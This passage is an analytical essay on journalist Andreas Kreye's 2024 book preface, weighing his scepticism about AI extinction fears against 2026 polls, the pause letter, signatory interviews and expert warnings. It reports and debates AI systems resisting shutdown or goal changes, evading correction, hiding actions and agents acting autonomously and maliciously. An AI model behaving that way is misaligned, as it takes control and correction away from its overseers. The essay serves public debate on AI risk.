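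That is a brief judgement on the warnings. It places them in a tradition of belief, and Kreye does the same with the hopeful camp. The summary is too short to show whether he makes exceptions, for instance for a scientist who came to fear AI by comparing how brains and computers learn.

The last two summaries are about AI after ChatGPT. The chapter "Superintelligence" covers how AI became the new operating system of the world "although it produced a lot of nonsense". The title is presumably ironic, since the nonsense comes from existing chatbots. In the final chapter, AI learns to recognise feelings, a power struggle over the control of AI begins, and Europe declares itself the centre of a digital humanism. Kreye doesn't say in the summary who is fighting for control, but the natural reading is that it is people and institutions rather than AI itself.

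Another chapter is about Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the pause letter. Its summary describes how Musk went from carmaker to richest man in the world and then to owner of Twitter, which he opened to political extremists. The summary does not mention his warnings about AI.

### Where the three readings fit

Kreye accepts more of the case for alarm than his mockery suggests. In the first chapter he writes that AI gave machines abilities which their own creators would soon understand only in principle. He also says that machines had carried out a person's will ever since early humans used a club to roll a stone downhill, and that machines that make decisions themselves were something new. People who fear a loss of control usually start from these two points, but Kreye draws no frightening conclusion from them. When he does mention mortal danger to humanity in that chapter, he says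 humanity keeps bringing it on itself through war, gluttony and the plundering of nature.

Kreye's criticism seems milder than that of Urs Gasser, who complained in TUM's interview that the pause letter deflected attention from more important questions. Kreye seems to think that the pioneers are talking about the wrong thing and that the public has sensibly ignored them. His ranking of fears and his passage on fairy dust fit the view that the warnings are a distraction, but if he is right that the end of humanity is the least of people's worries, and that they worry about jobs and false news instead, the warnings did not distract them very much.

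There is almost no evidence that Kreye sees the warnings as a strategy by AI companies. He blames OpenAI for releasing an unfinished product, and he thinks the industry has more power than any private business should. He also notes, in the case of McCarthy's grant, that a well-chosen phrase can bring in money. These views come close to the suspicion that the heads of AI companies signed the extinction statement because it made their products sound powerful, but he doesn't voice that suspicion in the preface. There he presents the people who talk about the end of the world as pioneers of AI and says nothing about their motives.

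## How well do his arguments stand up?

In the preface to his 2024 book, Kreye argues that people worry about other things, that nobody knows how AI will turn out, and that 35 years of digital life have given people enough practice to manage without fear. He doesn't argue directly that AI cannot end humanity. These claims are more modest than his flat denials of 2015 and 2018, which makes them easier to defend, but they also prove less.

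### What people fear

Kreye writes that the end of humanity is the least of people's worries about AI. His American figures roughly match the answers to a question that Pew Research Center (2026) has asked for years. In 2021, 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and in 2023, 52% were. But being more concerned than excited is milder than being afraid, and the question doesn't mention extinction, so the answers can't show where extinction ranks among people's worries. In the preface, Kreye names Pew and the Bavarian institute but no particular study by either.

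A poll that asked Americans about extinction partly supports him. In March 2026 the polling company YouGov found that 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about misinformation and 83% about personal privacy. *Technology and Its Effects poll results* reports that 14% were very concerned about the end of the human race and 63% about misinformation. YouGov asked about technology in general rather than AI, but the concerns rank in the order Kreye gave.

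Six months later that order looked less certain. After warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Part of the gap comes from wording, since people more readily agree that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. But opinion had also changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives it barely moved, from 45% to 44%.

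So on a plain reading, extinction is no longer the least of Americans' worries, and it was already a common worry when Kreye was writing. He is still right that most of them worry more about people, since 52% in Quinnipiac's September poll were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. The fear of extinction may also be shallow. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Kreye made the same claim about Germans, but none of these polls covers them.

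The bigger problem is that public fear is not a measure of danger. Anyone who counted the public's calm in 2024 against the pioneers would have to count its alarm in September 2026 in their favour, but neither is evidence of whether they were right. Heil and von Wendt's *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), an interview in a journal of technology assessment, gives a reason to distrust public opinion on this subject. Karl von Wendt, a German novelist with a doctorate in AI, said that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had signed a later appeal about the risks, was no expert on AI but knew a lot about the mental weaknesses that make it hard to judge new, large-scale risks.

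Kreye could reply that he meant to tell anxious readers that their fears about jobs and false news were reasonable, not to measure danger. He gave a separate reason for calling those fears reasonable, which is that digital technology has been making these problems worse for some time. The reason is fair, but it supports only the fears on his list. He offers little against the fear he leaves off beyond the remark that AI is a technology.

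### Nobody knows

Kreye says that nobody knows whether AI will harm humanity, and also that nobody needs to be afraid of it. These claims are hard to reconcile. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Somebody who believed this could truthfully say that things would probably be fine and that nobody knows. But with about 8 billion people alive, that 1% chance amounts to 80 million deaths on average, nearly the population of Germany. If a six-month pause cut the chance by a tenth, to 0.9%, it would save 8 million lives on average.

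Precaution can also do harm, as Kreye hints when he writes that AI might help with disease. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would otherwise prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-month pause would lead to 3 million more deaths. If the pause also cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, then in a world of 8 billion people it would save 8 million lives on average at a 1% risk, which makes it worthwhile. At a 0.1% risk, it would save only 800,000 and do more harm than good.

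How well his arguments stand up therefore depends on the probability of doom, which nobody knows. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reports estimates ranging from AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton put the chance at 10% to 20%, but added that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

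It would be reasonable to stop quoting these figures, but the fact that nobody can calculate the chance is no reason to treat it as zero. To be confident that it is one in a million, a person would have to know a great deal about how future systems will behave, and Kreye argues that nobody does.

His best answer is that he rejects fear, not caution, and a driver can indeed wear a seat belt without being frightened of the car. But this weakens his case against the people who signed the warnings, because they called for audits, regulators and making AI risk a global priority, which are all forms of caution.

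### Thirty-five years of practice

Kreye bases his confidence on experience, mostly with machines that couldn't do much unless somebody was using them. But he himself writes that AI can now act on its own.

Von Wendt explained why this matters by comparing an AI system to a builder. The client has to explain exactly what he wants, the builder may prefer to do as little as possible for the money, and the faults may not show for years. Von Wendt said all three problems are worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they do other people and can't take it to court. He expected a conflict of interest to follow almost inevitably once a system can make long-term plans that include itself. Like Jaan Tallinn, he thought such a system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off and, he added, from changing its goal. In early 2024 he didn't think GPT-4 made such plans. If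 later systems do, years of practice with systems that don't may not help much.

Kreye's thirty years of learning to live with new technology were a long series of revisions, and that kind of practice also helps only if people survive their mistakes. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg who signed the pause letter, made this point in *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the letter's early signatories. He said that developers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with today's AI there may be cases in which they have only one chance.

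Kreye has a good reply in his own book, in the chapter on how Mark Zuckerberg lost control of Facebook. The company's algorithms maximized attention regardless of the consequences, which is already a version of what von Wendt fears.

The Facebook example fits only part of the argument about existential risk. Facebook's algorithms never tried to stop anybody from correcting them, and Zuckerberg could have switched them off at any time if he had been willing to lose the money. Over the past thirty-five years, people have given machines plenty of badly chosen goals, but no machine has resisted its owner. And if one of the richest companies in the world did lose control of a program that only sorted posts, the example is an odd way to reassure people and much better support for Kreye's advice to be cautious.

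### Whose loss of control?

Kreye separates horror scenarios from concrete fears, yet loss of control, the first concrete fear on his list, is also central to the pause letter. Most Americans would probably not see a sharp line either. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about 8 in 10 think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that about as many want the government to protect workers.

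Many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought both sorts of danger arise because nobody can explain why large AI models do what they do. Alessandro Saffiotti, a computer scientist at Örebro in Sweden, said people were building systems too complex to understand and control, and might still use them in ways that affect human lives. His warning could apply to a bank's loan software or to a superintelligence. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, described the underlying mistake: "You ask for something, but not what you should have asked for". Facebook made that mistake, and the pioneers fear somebody will make it with a much more capable machine.

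Kreye could still defend his distinction by basing it on whether people can regain control. People who have lost control of their data can go to court or vote for a stricter law, and sometimes they win. Von Wendt defined an uncontrollable AI as one that makes decisions automatically and can get around everything people do to correct or prevent those decisions, so people could not regain control from it. Kreye could then take the loss of control over data seriously and still doubt that people will ever lose control to such an AI.

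The two kinds also call for different remedies. Laws that restrain powerful companies, which Kreye favours, may be enough for the first. Von Wendt wanted developers to stop developing general-purpose AI until they know how to control it, and to invest instead in specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. So the distinction is useful, though Kreye doesn't draw it in the preface.

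### Why people signed

If the two dangers have a common cause, someone might sign a letter about one out of concern for the other. In a study written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec found that many people had done so. They emailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter who had public addresses, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the signatories.

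Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, signed even though he thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and so did Moshe Vardi of Rice University, who disagreed with almost every line. The signatories mostly wanted the public and regulators to pay attention, and some hoped to give companies an excuse to slow down. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud, weapons, and lonely people who become attached to chatbots. A few, such as the software researcher James Koppel, worried most about existential risk.

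The sample is small and leans towards MIT, as Struckman and Kupiec admit, and about three quarters of the people they contacted did not contribute. Those who did also approved how the paper presented them, so it is unlikely to reveal unflattering motives. Still, the study counts against the view that signatories wanted to distract from present harms, since many of them used a letter about runaway machines to draw attention to those harms. Urs Gasser's complaint about what the public hears still holds, because far more people saw the letter than will ever see the interviews.

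The findings also make it harder to read the signatures as a sign of expert alarm. The long list was not a count of experts who fear for humanity, and most of the people in the study had priorities closer to Kreye's than to the Future of Life Institute's.

None of this applies to the extinction statement. A person can sign a long letter and disagree with half of it, but the statement is a single sentence about extinction. Critics therefore tend to question the signatories' motives. Reinhard Heil, who interviewed von Wendt, raised the German columnist Sascha Lobo's charge that it suits AI companies to talk about speculative future risks because this diverts attention from present ones. That charge combines the distraction and strategy readings.

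Von Wendt partly agreed, saying he understood people who distrust Elon Musk or Sam Altman. Both, he said, were doing everything they could to bring about the risks they warned of, and they might be speaking out of business calculation or self-importance. But he said more than 200 well-known scientists had also signed the extinction statement, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had been warning about uncontrollable AI for years. He found it arrogant of Lobo to call such people "useful idiots" and wanted to discuss the arguments instead of guessing at motives.

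He is right that the suspicion doesn't apply to Hinton. But "useful" describes effects, and a sincere scientist can still help a company sell its product. By 2026 that help was hard to see. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. The poll can't rule out that large companies might still profit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

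The people Kreye mocks in the preface are pioneers of AI, not company heads in general. To show that they are wrong, he would need an argument about the machines, but the ones he made in earlier years were mostly about consciousness and cruelty, and the pioneers' case requires neither.

### The evidence of 2026

Since Kreye's book came out, alarm has spread among the people who build AI systems. In September 2026 researchers at Anthropic publicly warned that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity, and one of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", according to Axios. Axios also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. For that, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. But Axios noted that some AI agents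 had recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

A cynic might dismiss Altman's statement to Axios that AI models were developing faster than people could anticipate as flattering to the company that builds them. Coxon's warning that no other human activity is so dangerous is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because it is also an argument for stopping that activity. Neither the warnings nor the misbehaving agents show that extinction is likely, but the agents' behavior makes the comparison to "a monster" less absurd than it was in 2024.

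The best recent statement of a view close to Kreye's is *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026), by Matthias Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn, from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. It criticised a Der Spiegel cover story that compared AI to the atomic bomb. Kettemann and Efferenn saw many creeping dangers instead of one existential threat. Software already helps to decide who gets a loan, which shifts people work and which news they read, and it can repeat old prejudices when its makers train it on past decisions. Kettemann and Efferenn thought that talk of killing machines distracts even from the military danger, because it leaves out the discussions on autonomous weapons that states have held at the United Nations since 2014.

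Kettemann and Efferenn go further than Kreye, who thinks AI can now act on its own. They write that machines "do not simply act" but that people deploy them. They are right about responsibility, since somebody always built the system and switched it on. Their claim is less convincing as a forecast, because people can be fully responsible for a machine and still be unable to stop it. They recommend humble systems, which pause and consult a person when a case is too complex for them. That is good advice for a bank, but the researchers at Anthropic were warning about superintelligent AI that goes rogue, and such a system would be unlikely to consult anyone.
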